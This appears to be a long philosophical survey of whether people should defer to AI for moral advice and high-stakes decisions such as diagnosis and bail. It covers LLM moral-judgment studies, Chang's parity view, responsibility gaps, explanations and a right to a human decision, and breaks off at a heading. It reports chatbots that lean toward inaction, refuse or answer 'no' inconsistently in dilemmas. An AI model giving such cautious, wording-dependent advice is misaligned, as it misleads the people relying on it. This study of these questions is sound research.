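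A second study, with 474 participants, reworded the same dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. Suppose an employee asks one day, "Should I report my employer?" and the next day, "Should I keep quiet?" An adviser biased towards inaction will answer no and then yes, which is consistent. An adviser biased towards the word "no" will answer no both times, telling her to keep quiet on the first day and to speak up on the second. Most of the models leaned towards "no", but the human participants did not. A third study, with 491 participants, found the same two biases in everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

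Other researchers have shown how much a verdict can depend on the wording, the model and chance. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers could shift when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models the same questions 1,000 times each. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it.

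| Advice | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley: pull the lever | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| Trolley: do not pull it | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Trolley: no clear answer, or a refusal | 27.8% | 0.8% |
| Footbridge: push the man | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| Footbridge: do not push him | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| Footbridge: no clear answer, or a refusal | 11.0% | 40.5% |

These figures put an upper limit on a model's reliability, even without an agreed list of correct answers. GPT-4o gave 722 clear answers to the trolley problem, 415 for pulling the lever and 307 against. If the question has a right answer, at least 307 of those answers, or 43 percent, were wrong. But a model that always gives the same answer may be wrong every time, so o1-mini's near-total consistency about the lever does not show that it is a good adviser. If the question has no right answer, GPT-4o's unclear replies may have been its best ones.

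These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. Anyone who wants to defer to a newer model can run the same tests on it.

### Why people's ratings do not measure correctness

Many people dislike the idea of machines making moral choices, but a machine's moral advice may still impress them. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the New York Times. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

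The participants had no correct answers to compare the advice with. They could judge how well it was written and how far it matched their own opinions, but if they could reliably recognise correct moral advice, they would have less need of an adviser. They also judged each piece of advice by itself. An employee told to keep quiet and another told to speak up may both find the advice thoughtful, and neither will notice the conflict without seeing both answers.

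Ratings may have helped cause these biases. In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for use as a chatbot showed both biases. A version without this tuning did not, nor did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. In Dolan (2025), *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier blames attempts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. This evidence covers only one family of models, but it fits the idea that people who rate answers one at a time may reward cautious ones without seeing that the caution depends on the wording.

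Agreement with ordinary people's verdicts does not measure correctness either. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early GPT-3.5 models reproduced a familiar pattern, in which people more readily accept sacrificing one person to save others when they do not have to kill him with their own hands. Philosophers dispute whether this pattern reflects moral insight or a bias, so the models may have copied a mistake. Researchers can also lose a reasonable answer by making models choose. When the models in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* declined to answer on the grounds that they had no moral preferences, the researchers told them to pick one of the options.

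So the evidence to date does not show that models are the reliable advisers Enoch's argument needs. The clinician can still use a model in the way Hills allows, by asking for the considerations on each side and judging them herself. She can also ask whether to continue treatment and then, in a new conversation, whether to stop it. If both answers are no, she knows not to rely on the model's verdict.

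### The small-improvement argument

Hills and Enoch both discuss questions that have a right answer. But when two options are on a par, as the lives of a musician and an accountant may be, there is no right answer. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, considers someone deciding between a career in law and one in graphic design. The person may judge that neither is better, but a simple test suggests that this does not make them equally good.

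A legal career with an extra £500 a year is better than the same career without it. If the original legal career were exactly as good as the design career, the better-paid version would have to be better than the design career, just as adding a gram to one of two equal weights tips the scales. But few people who are torn between law and design would think that £500 settles the matter. If the extra money does not make law the better choice, the two careers were not equal.

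No single numerical score can represent this pattern. Suppose a program gives each career a score, u. Since neither L nor G is better, u(L) must equal u(G). Since L+ is better than L, u(L+) must be greater than u(L), and therefore greater than u(G), so the program has to recommend the better-paid legal career over G. Changing the scores does not help, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

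Chang concludes that the two careers are on a par and in the same neighbourhood of value overall. She distinguishes parity from cases where two options cannot be compared at all, and from cases where a vague concept makes it indeterminate which is better. She thinks tossing a coin is permissible in those cases, but not when options are on a par, unless there is an outside reason for it, such as saving time.

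### Whether the options are only hard to compare

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, reply that one career is better or the two are equal, but the person cannot tell which. This would also explain her reaction to the £500. Suppose she thinks law could be anything from 10 points worse than design to 10 points better, and that £500 is worth one point. After the raise, law could be anything from 9 points worse to 11 points better, so she still does not know which to choose. The small-improvement argument works only if she can judge that law with the raise is not better than design, rather than merely failing to see that it is better.

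Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, rejects epistemicism but doesn't argue against it at length. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how unhappy his mother would be, because the difficulty lies in how to weigh such different values.

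An epistemicist can answer that the student knows all the consequences but not the correct weights. But then there must be an exact rate at which a contribution to the war makes up for a mother's unhappiness, even though nothing in the student's situation or values seems to set one. A defender of parity has to explain how a person can choose rationally when neither option is better and the two are not equal.

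The dispute matters for deference because an AI could know which career is better, and so give the person a reason to follow its advice, only if the epistemicist is right. Even then, she would have trouble telling a good adviser from a bad one, because nobody can check which career was better and record how often the AI was right.

### Identifying a hard choice

Wang asks whether an AI agent could at least recognise that it faces a hard choice. He calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. He includes smaller choices too, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture.

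When a system has several goals, engineers often give each goal a weight and have the system add up the weighted scores. A self-driving car's planning software scores possible paths on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the one with the best total. Such a system cannot represent two options as incommensurable, because it compares them by a single number.

The main alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards an option if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sending livers further gave sicker patients a better chance of getting one but meant longer journeys. The researchers identified the rules that could not be improved on one measure without doing worse on another, and left the choice among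 those to policymakers.

This method does not identify hard choices either. It keeps both Barcelona and Lisbon on the list, but it also keeps both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect, even though nobody would find that choice hard. It would also keep two exactly equal options with different strengths. Flagging every case in which a system gives its options similar probabilities would not help, because the system might do so when the options are equal or when it lacks information.

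A language model can describe the holiday choice as hard and explain why. Wang doubts that this amounts to identifying a hard choice, because he thinks the model is predicting text and not weighing anything it cares about. List and the functionalists would dispute this account of the model. Wang also makes a narrower point that does not depend on it, which is that research on how models handle dilemmas has not separated incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

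Training on people's choices will not easily fill the gap. If Wang chooses Lisbon, he may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about what he wants from a holiday. A system given only the booking cannot tell which of these happened. Researchers could ask people to label choices as incommensurable, but Wang doubts that most respondents could distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

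Wang proposes giving an agent several scoring models with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way to trade one goal against another. If one option scores highest in every model, the agent prefers it. If no option does, the agent reports a hard choice. Wang has not built such a system, but an example with invented scores out of ten shows how it would work. Model 1 gives architecture a weight of 0.4 and price a weight of 0.6, and Model 2 reverses these weights.

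| Option | Architecture | Price | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Lisbon | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 5 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper | 5 | 10 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Model 1 ranks Lisbon higher and Model 2 ranks Barcelona higher, so the agent reports a hard choice. The models still disagree if Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper, a result that a single score cannot produce. If Lisbon becomes much cheaper, both models rank it higher and the choice is no longer hard.

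In the bail example, such a system might include every ratio of harms from F = 2D to F = 4D. The thresholds for detention would then run from 25 to 50 percent. The system would release a defendant with a 10 percent risk, detain one with a 60 percent risk and report a hard choice for one with a 30 percent risk.

However, the designers have to decide which weights are permissible, and the wider the range they allow, the more often the system will report a hard choice. The calculation would also be the same if one ratio of weights were correct and the designers did not know which. The system would therefore apply its designers' view of which choices are hard, and could not determine this independently.

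### Resolving a hard choice

An agent that has identified a hard choice can easily pick an option at random. Wang does not count this as resolving the choice, because the agent would still have no preference. People can sometimes resolve a hard choice by reconsidering what they want. If Sartre's student decides after long thought that he must fight, he has changed his priorities and, to some extent, himself.

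Wang thinks that no existing AI agent can do the same, though he does not claim to have proved it impossible. Some systems can modify their objectives, but they do so under learning rules that people wrote to serve human purposes. He is also unsure whether anyone should want such an agent. If it could revise its priorities, they might drift away from those of its users, who would find it harder to tell what it was pursuing. People may also want to make some trade-offs between values themselves.

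Chang's view is stronger. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang argues people facing a hard choice can either commit or drift. Someone who commits to a life with Harry gives herself a new reason to choose him over Tom or Dick, while someone who drifts into living with him chooses him without creating such a reason. Chang holds that machines can never create these reasons for people, even if they can predict how a person would commit.

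Her argument is most convincing for personal choices. Even if an AI agent could make a commitment, the commitment would be the agent's own and would not commit the woman using it to Harry.

### Bringing in a human

Chang therefore wants developers to build machines that recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for a human. In an interview for Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a student journalist objected that machines without this ability would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such machines to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a certain person and live in a certain city. None of these choices need be bad, but a child who always follows her parents' advice becomes the person they wanted and never exercises her own power to commit.

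Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang with the roboticist Nick Hawes, that uses simplified "toy" models. The UK's AI Security Institute lists it among the projects it funds. In the team's recruitment example, a rule-based system ranks candidates but alerts the hiring committee when two of them are on a par. The committee then says which values matter most for the job, and its answer also affects how the system handles later cases. The team is also building a prototype app that would use a language model to help people work through personal choices and ask them what they are willing to commit to. The work is at an early stage, and the faculty's account includes no results from users.

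Wang objects that stopping for a human would defeat the purpose of some systems. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. He also notes that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without expecting it to recognise hard ones, though he thinks the problem grows as AI systems become more general and less closely supervised. He sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, where little depends on the result.

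In public decisions, resolving hard choices individually can also lead to unequal treatment. If two judges each receive a defendant with a 30 percent risk, one may commit to liberty and release the defendant, while the other commits to safety and orders jail. A court that wants to treat such defendants alike needs a shared policy, so it should involve humans when it sets the policy as well as when the system reports a hard case.

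### Whether an outsourced choice is one's own

Chang writes about choices that a person's values leave open, while Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, writes about algorithms that lead people away from values they already hold. He adopts the philosopher David Brink's definition, under which a person decides authentically when she acts on ideals she sincerely accepts on reflection at the time.

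One of his examples is Georgia, a graduate student in philosophy who is thinking of switching to law. She wants to consult a representative range of views before deciding. Without her knowledge, a group of law schools has paid a search engine to promote articles that favour law school. She reads them and starts preparing for the entrance test. Even if every article is accurate, she has not decided in the way she was committed to deciding.

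Karlan thinks the risk is greatest when the decision is complex, the algorithm is opaque, the user knows little about it, and she relies on it substantially while still making the decision herself. A hiring manager who cares about fairness may meet all four conditions if she uses a commercial program to cut 250 applications to 15. The program may reject good candidates because of features it associates with poor performance, and she has no way to find out. If a human assistant had rejected them for not being the "right kind of people", she could have asked why and refused to use the list.

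His account is less convincing when an algorithm's error is accidental. In another of his cases, a doctor wants to respect an unconscious patient's wishes but can learn them only from a program that predicts patients' preferences. The program predicts that the patient would want aggressive treatment, the doctor provides it, and the patient later says she would have refused. Karlan thinks the doctor's decision was inauthentic because it went against her commitment to respecting the patient's wishes, and he points to the regret she would feel. But the doctor acted on that commitment as well as she could. She can regret what happened to the patient without having been untrue to herself.

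Karlan does not think authenticity should override everything else. If software stops a car from hitting a pedestrian, it does not matter whether the braking expressed the driver's values. Authenticity may also be worth little when the values are bad. A manager who does not care about fairness decides authentically when she uses a biased list, but that does not make her decision any better.

Karlan recommends using opaque algorithms sparingly, choosing interpretable models where possible, and teaching users how such systems work. Georgia might have searched more widely if she had known that others can manipulate search results. These measures help people who know what they value, but they do less for someone whose values support both options. Karlan leaves open what authenticity requires in that case.

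Deferring to an algorithm can also be authentic. If a doctor cares above all about curing her patients and has good evidence that a system diagnoses them more accurately than she does, she acts on her own ideals when she accepts its diagnosis. Georgia could not use this defense for letting a program choose her career, because she has no comparable evidence that it would choose well.

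## What is owed to the people a decision affects

A patient may object to his doctor following an AI system even when the system is right more often than any doctor and following it is consistent with her own values. He might complain that nobody took his case seriously, that nobody will answer for a mistake, that nobody can tell him the reasons, or that he never accepted the process.

### Bearing the moral weight

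Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that judges and doctors wrong people by handing grave decisions to AI, even if the AI would reach the same verdicts as human experts. Her argument has four steps:

1. Every person is entitled to recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents.
2. When a grave decision falls to someone with a duty to the person concerned, such as his judge or doctor, she gives him this respect only if she bears the decision's moral weight. She has to endorse the verdict for him in particular, understand what it will do to his life, and take responsibility for it.
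3. An AI system cannot bear this weight, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
4. A judge or doctor who lets a system decide therefore denies him recognition respect, even if the verdict is correct.

The second step can be tested without settling what AI systems lack, which critics of the third step would dispute. If, as before, a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and an AI system 95 percent, relying on the doctor alone rather than the system means 150 more wrong diagnoses in every 1,000. Suppose a patient dies because her doctor missed a treatable disease that the system would have detected. Although the doctor took her seriously, she would surely have preferred a diagnosis that could have saved her life.

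Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and asks people who choose it to be clear about what they are giving up. On her view, then, other considerations can outweigh this loss. They may well do so in the most serious cases, where a wrong decision does the most harm, but these are also the cases in which she says people have a right to a human decision.

The doctor may be able to avoid the loss by adopting the system's diagnosis, telling the patient herself, discussing what to do next and answering for her reliance on the system. People often endorse verdicts they did not reach, as a surgeon does when she operates based on a pathologist's report. Susienka doubts this would work in practice, because human supervisors would feel pressure to go along with the system. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a report for the Council of Europe, that such people may become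 "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada that illustrates the danger. An AI tool would read the transcripts and documents from hearings on unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would take less work and prompt no investigation.

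A referee who spends five minutes on a case can hardly take in what losing the money would mean for the claimant, so the claimant gets a human decision in form only. The same would be true if an overworked official had spent five minutes on the file without any software. Susienka's argument therefore supports a right to someone with the time and attention to take a case seriously, which costs far more to provide than a signature. If the only alternative is an official who has neither, using a machine does not deprive the claimant of respect he would otherwise have received. Susienka worries that relying on machines for this reason would weaken the incentive to hire and train better officials. That is a reason for a government to improve its offices, but it does little to help a claimant whose case comes up this week.

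Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics. "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me," she writes. But a judge who detains a man because he has missed court before is also relying on what she knows about people like him. Unlike the system, the judge can ask him about the missed date and learn that he was in hospital. That matters a great deal, but the advantage comes from hearing him out, which a court could also do before running the system again.

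*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) draws on Hannah Arendt's political philosophy for a related objection that would hold even if engineers removed every bias from the algorithms. Arendt valued encounters in which people meet as distinct individuals and equals, exchange views and sometimes begin something new. Algorithmic decisions leave less room for such encounters. This is a good reason for colleagues or neighbours to settle their common affairs by talking. The objection is weaker in a bail court, where one party can jail the other, and the article concedes that unequal power often makes such encounters hard or impossible.

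Handing decisions to AI may also diminish the people who would otherwise make them, since Susienka thinks that taking responsibility for one's society is part of a dignified life. A patient could object, in the way Enoch objects to the appeal to moral understanding, that the doctor has no right to risk his health for her own development. Susienka's argument is stronger for law. He cites Norman Spaulding's claim that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may come to doubt the law behind it, whereas a program could impose that sentence on ten thousand people before anyone noticed a reason for doubt.

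### Who answers for a mistake

Susienka's complaint applies even to correct decisions. The better-known worry is about mistakes. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible, and he called this a responsibility gap. Applied to a hospital, the argument goes as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
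2. A system that learns from data can behave in ways that its makers and users could neither foresee nor control.
3. When such behaviour harms a patient, the makers and users are therefore not responsible.
4. The system is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing. Because he also held that an army can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Without a premise that someone must be responsible, a responsibility gap may be regrettable, but it does not show that anyone should refuse to use the machine.

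The third step is the weakest. A hospital using a system with 95 percent accuracy can foresee about 50 errors in every 1,000 cases, even if it cannot foresee which patients the system will get wrong. By using the system anyway, it accepts that risk on its patients' behalf and can be asked to justify doing so. The philosopher Dina Babushkina argues that relying on AI does not excuse the user, since it is "certainly not the same as a gun at the head or a hurricane". The user remains free and can look for information about the system. Marinus Ferreira similarly argues in *Inscrutable processes* that designers have to answer for the training data, the goal and the role they chose for a system.

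Being answerable for an error is different from deserving blame for it. Suppose the hospital tested the system thoroughly and chose it because it made fewer errors than the doctors. If the system misses a disease, the hospital may owe the patient an explanation and compensation even though nobody was careless. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but that can also be true when a careful doctor misses a rare disease. Patients do not refuse to see doctors for that reason, so it would be odd to refuse a system that makes fewer errors than they do.

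This reply assumes that institutions admit their part in what happens. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), call one way of avoiding this "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a questionable action by attributing it to an algorithm. An official who tells a claimant that "the computer refused you" is laundering agency if her department chose the computer's criteria. A department can make this harder by naming, before it uses a system, who must explain and correct its errors. It should name people who can change the system, since a referee with five minutes per case would be another crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little power to prevent.

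### Explanations

A person who knows whom to ask about a decision may still not get a useful answer. Kate Vredenburgh bases a moral right to an explanation on "informed self-advocacy", roughly a person's ability to look after her own interests when institutions have power over her. If an applicant knows how a bank assesses loans, she can pay off a debt before she applies. If the bank then rejects her application, an explanation may help her find a mistake and contest it.

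*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

Defenders of machines reply that human reasoning is opaque too. Huq suggests that a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and that both are in practice black boxes. The legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, goes further and argues that even honest judges with good reasons often give explanations that do not match how they decided. Her argument concerns judges who respond rationally to uncertainty about what they ought to do.

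In a hypothetical case, a judge thinks it 60 percent likely that she ought to detain a defendant and 40 percent likely that she ought to release him. She considers a wrongful detention five times as bad as a wrongful release. If a wrongful release counts as 1, the expected wrong is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for detention and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for release. She should therefore release him, although she thinks detention is probably right. Her written opinion would probably argue that release is correct and leave out the calculation.

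So requiring explanations to reveal exactly how a decision was made gives human judges no advantage, but Vredenburgh's argument does not need such a strict requirement. To contest a decision, a person mainly needs to know which rule the decision-maker applied and which facts about her it used. A points-based score can supply both, perhaps better than a judge can. A classifier that nobody can explain does not, and neither does an official who refuses an application without giving reasons. If people have a right to an explanation, it counts against unexplained decisions by both humans and algorithms.

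Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, calls for an explanation that a defendant can understand as giving reasons for imprisoning him. Saying that he resembles past defendants who offended may be a true and complete account of an algorithm's prediction, but it doesn't explain why the resemblance justifies jail. A court could supply that justification by defending its risk threshold and its choice of factors. Without it, a defendant has little to argue against when challenging a detention order.

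### The autonomy of the person judged

Rubel and colleagues think that many of people's worries about algorithms concern autonomy, roughly a person's capacity to govern her own life. One of their cases is Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin charged after a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge ordered a report that included risk scores from an algorithm called COMPAS, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. COMPAS uses information such as whether a person has a job, how stable his housing is and whether his associates are criminals. The company that makes it keeps the formula secret.

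Rubel and colleagues judge whether a system respects the people subject to it by asking what those people could reasonably endorse. They apply this test to school systems that grade teachers by estimating how much each adds to pupils' test scores. A teacher could reasonably reject a system that might get her dismissed for something she could not change. More accurate predictions would not always remove this kind of objection. Even if COMPAS correctly predicted that a man with criminal friends was more likely to offend, he could object to spending longer in prison because of what his friends had done.

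Ferreira defends reliance on systems that nobody can inspect. He calls it a division of deliberative labour, in which some people or machines do the thinking and others act on the result. A child who avoids touching a stove because she understands that it is hot is a "knowing conformer". If she avoids it only because her parents told her to, she is a "mere conformer", who follows guidance without grasping what justifies it, but she still avoids the burn. Similarly, a bank manager can approve sound loans by following an algorithm that compares applicants with past borrowers, even if nobody can explain its classifications. Most people rely on medical advice in the same way, since they could check it only by training as doctors.

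Ferreira calls mere conformity second-best. Suppose the manager notices that the algorithm considers a firm's customer reviews, but does not know how much weight it gives them. He may make mistakes if he starts judging applicants by their reviews himself. Systems can also learn misleading associations. Some skin-cancer programs learned to associate cancer with a ruler in the photograph, because doctors more often place one beside lesions that turn out to be cancerous. But Ferreira thinks people who insisted on understanding everything they rely on would achieve much less.

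Ferreira's argument succeeds for the bank manager, whose agency grows when he can assess more applicants. Ferreira says it also covers the businesses, because a working system of loans helps them too. That is true of businesses in general, but an applicant whom the algorithm wrongly refuses gains little, and she did not choose the algorithm. Ferreira also assumes that the process works and serves a worthwhile end, which the person it judges often disputes. He allows that legal judgment may be an exception, because some writers argue that the people who take part in it need real knowledge. His case for relying on inscrutable guidance is therefore compatible with Rubel and colleagues' test. A patient uses her autonomy when she chooses to follow an opaque system, but a defendant may still have grounds to reject one that a court imposes on him.

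### A right to a human decision

Some writers conclude that people have a right to have a human decide certain matters, however accurate machines become. European data-protection law already contains a limited version of this right. Tasioulas's essay gives one of the clearest arguments for the idea, though not in those terms. He writes that accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, and that patients may not care whether a person or a program makes it. Criminal sentencing seems different to him. Even if a robot judge were less biased and more consistent than a human one, using it would sacrifice the "reciprocity among fellow citizens" that he considers central to the rule of law.

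Tasioulas does not spell this out, but he may have two things in mind. A human judge lives under the laws she applies and could one day stand trial herself. A criminal sentence also expresses the community's condemnation, which seems to require a member of the community to express it. Neither point applies to a diagnosis. Bail falls in between. It does not condemn anyone, but Tasioulas criticises *Noise* for treating it as essentially a forecast, when the decision also involves the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the defendant's dependents.

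Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds none of them sufficient. He first points out that people design every system, so the right would mean nothing if any human involvement satisfied it. It has to mean that a human exercises judgment after the machine has classified someone. He then raises several doubts:

- **Dignity.** A hearing before a human can be humiliating. A powerful stranger discusses the person's failings in public and may take a dislike to her. An impersonal machine may be easier on her dignity.
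- **Participation.** American defendants may represent themselves even if it does not help their case, which might suggest that the law values taking part for its own sake. But most defendants have a lawyer speak for them, so Huq thinks that the law mainly protects their choice of who does so.
- **Mercy.** A person may want a human in the hope of leniency, but nobody is entitled to mercy.
- **Cost.** A human reviewer may introduce more errors than she corrects, which Huq calls "undue process". After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply and almost doubled in some places.

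Huq also mentions Flint, Michigan. In 2018, community pressure led the city to replace a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes with human judgment, which found far fewer of them. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", including protections for due process, privacy and equality. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese presents this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and thinks the public's preference for humans may fade. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees that this right has failed to secure accuracy or dignity, and looks for other legal ways to foster human agency.

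Huq's point about dignity is persuasive against anyone who assumes that human decisions are always respectful, but it does not refute Susienka, who can agree that a contemptuous judge fails to give recognition respect. Huq's point about mercy is weaker. A prisoner has no right to a pardon but might still have a complaint if the state abolished the power to grant one. Similarly, a defendant might have a right to a judge who can show mercy, even without a right to mercy itself.

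Cox doubts that a right to a better decision can replace a right to a human one, because the former assumes that people know what "better" means. Engineers usually have to fix a system's objective when they build it, and the system may then be unable to account for the possibility that the objective is wrong. A bail program built on F = 4D would keep its 25 percent threshold however unsure its designers were about that ratio, unless a court reviewed it periodically.

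Huq comes closest to Tasioulas's argument in a footnote about the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who connects the law's claim on citizens' allegiance to their participation as equals. Huq does not find this convincing, but he admits he may not have a complete answer to it. The disagreement matters most for punishment, where the state claims moral authority over the person it punishes. It matters much less for decisions about pipes and diagnoses, where Huq's argument from results seems decisive.

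### Whether the holder can waive it

A white paper from the Oxford University Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes a qualified right that would prohibit AI systems from making certain decisions and could let people opt out of or appeal the AI decisions it permits. A person offered an opt-out can decline to use it, but no one can consent to a decision that the right prohibits.

The choice between them depends on whom the right protects. If it protects the person judged from disrespect, she should normally be able to give it up, as Loomis gave up his right to a jury trial. The patient who would live if the machine decided and die if the doctor did could then choose the machine. Susienka herself would let people have AI judges if they want them, and mentions people whom a country's courts have long treated unfairly. But if the right also protects the judge's dignity or the relationship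 among citizens, one defendant's consent is not enough, because other people have an interest in how the state punishes.

People may also consent under pressure. A defendant in jail who is offered a machine's decision today or a judge's in three months may accept the machine's only to avoid the wait. The choice is free only if the court has enough judges to make a human hearing a reasonable option.

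It also matters when defendants can ask for a judge. Suppose the system and the judges each release 60 percent of defendants, and their decisions are independent. If everyone the system refuses to release can then ask for a judge, and does, the court would release 84 percent of defendants (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) without having decided to be more lenient. The judges would also never see the people the system had released by mistake. A court could avoid this by asking defendants to choose between the system and a judge before they see the score, while still letting anyone correct an error in their file.

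## Comparisons of human and algorithmic accuracy

According to the argument from track records, a person should follow a source that is right more often than she is. Applying this argument requires measuring how often each is right. Psychologists began comparing the accuracy of formulas and people in the middle of the twentieth century. Economists have since compared algorithms with judges, and medical researchers have compared language models with doctors.

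### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, the psychologist behind the broken-leg example, published a book comparing the predictions of clinicians with those of statistical formulas. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Both start with the same facts about a person, such as test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a judgment. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure combines them. The comparison is about how to combine information, regardless of who collects it, so a formula can use a psychologist's impression from an interview.

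*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of studies on human health and behaviour. The mechanical method was about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that there were 136 studies and that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5 percent of them. In roughly half of the studies, neither method was clearly more accurate. The formula may still be preferable in those cases, since it costs much less than an hour of a psychologist's time.

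Kleinberg and colleagues admire this early work but find it hard to judge how robust it is. Most studies could check predictions only for people with recorded outcomes. A hiring study, for example, could compare a formula with a manager only on the applicants the firm had hired. Some studies also judged predictions by one narrow outcome, such as job performance, when the employer cared about several.

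### Consistency

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a judge may treat two similar defendants differently because she is tired or because one looks frightening. Psychologists call this unwanted variation "noise", and it lowers accuracy even when the judge's usual way of weighing the facts is sound.

Suppose a person's usual method would predict correctly in 80 percent of cases, but in a random fifth of cases her mood leads her to predict the opposite. She will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases. A program that applied her usual method every time would be right in 80 percent, even though everything in it came from her.

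Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar among New York bail judges. They trained an algorithm to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, ignoring what the defendant did afterwards, and then simulated releasing defendants in order, starting with those it predicted judges were most likely to release. The algorithm did much better than the real judges. The judges had seen things that were not in the data, such as each defendant's clothes and demeanour. If this information had helped them, the algorithm should have done worse. Part of its advantage may have come from averaging the views of many judges, as well as from removing each judge's inconsistency.

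Consistency is valuable only when the rule is good, because a formula with a wrong weight repeats the mistake in every case. Language models may not have this consistency, which was the main advantage of Meehl's formulas. Some gave different moral advice when researchers reworded a dilemma.

### New York judges and an algorithm

The New York study covers 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 who went before a judge for a release decision. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date, so Kleinberg and colleagues trained their main algorithm to predict that. They call a missed court date "crime" for convenience, which makes the headline results easy to misread. The judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear.

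The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier trees predicted worst. It uses a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. Among the 1 percent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, the judges released 48.5 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear in court.

In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that releasing the same number of people, starting with those at lowest predicted risk, would have cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the court could have jailed 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Because each estimate holds one outcome fixed, neither requires weighing the harm of jail against the harm of a missed date, as setting a bail threshold would. In the working paper, they repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants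 in 40 large urban counties, this time predicting either a missed date or a new arrest. The gains were smaller, at 18.8 percent less crime or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail.

### Defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

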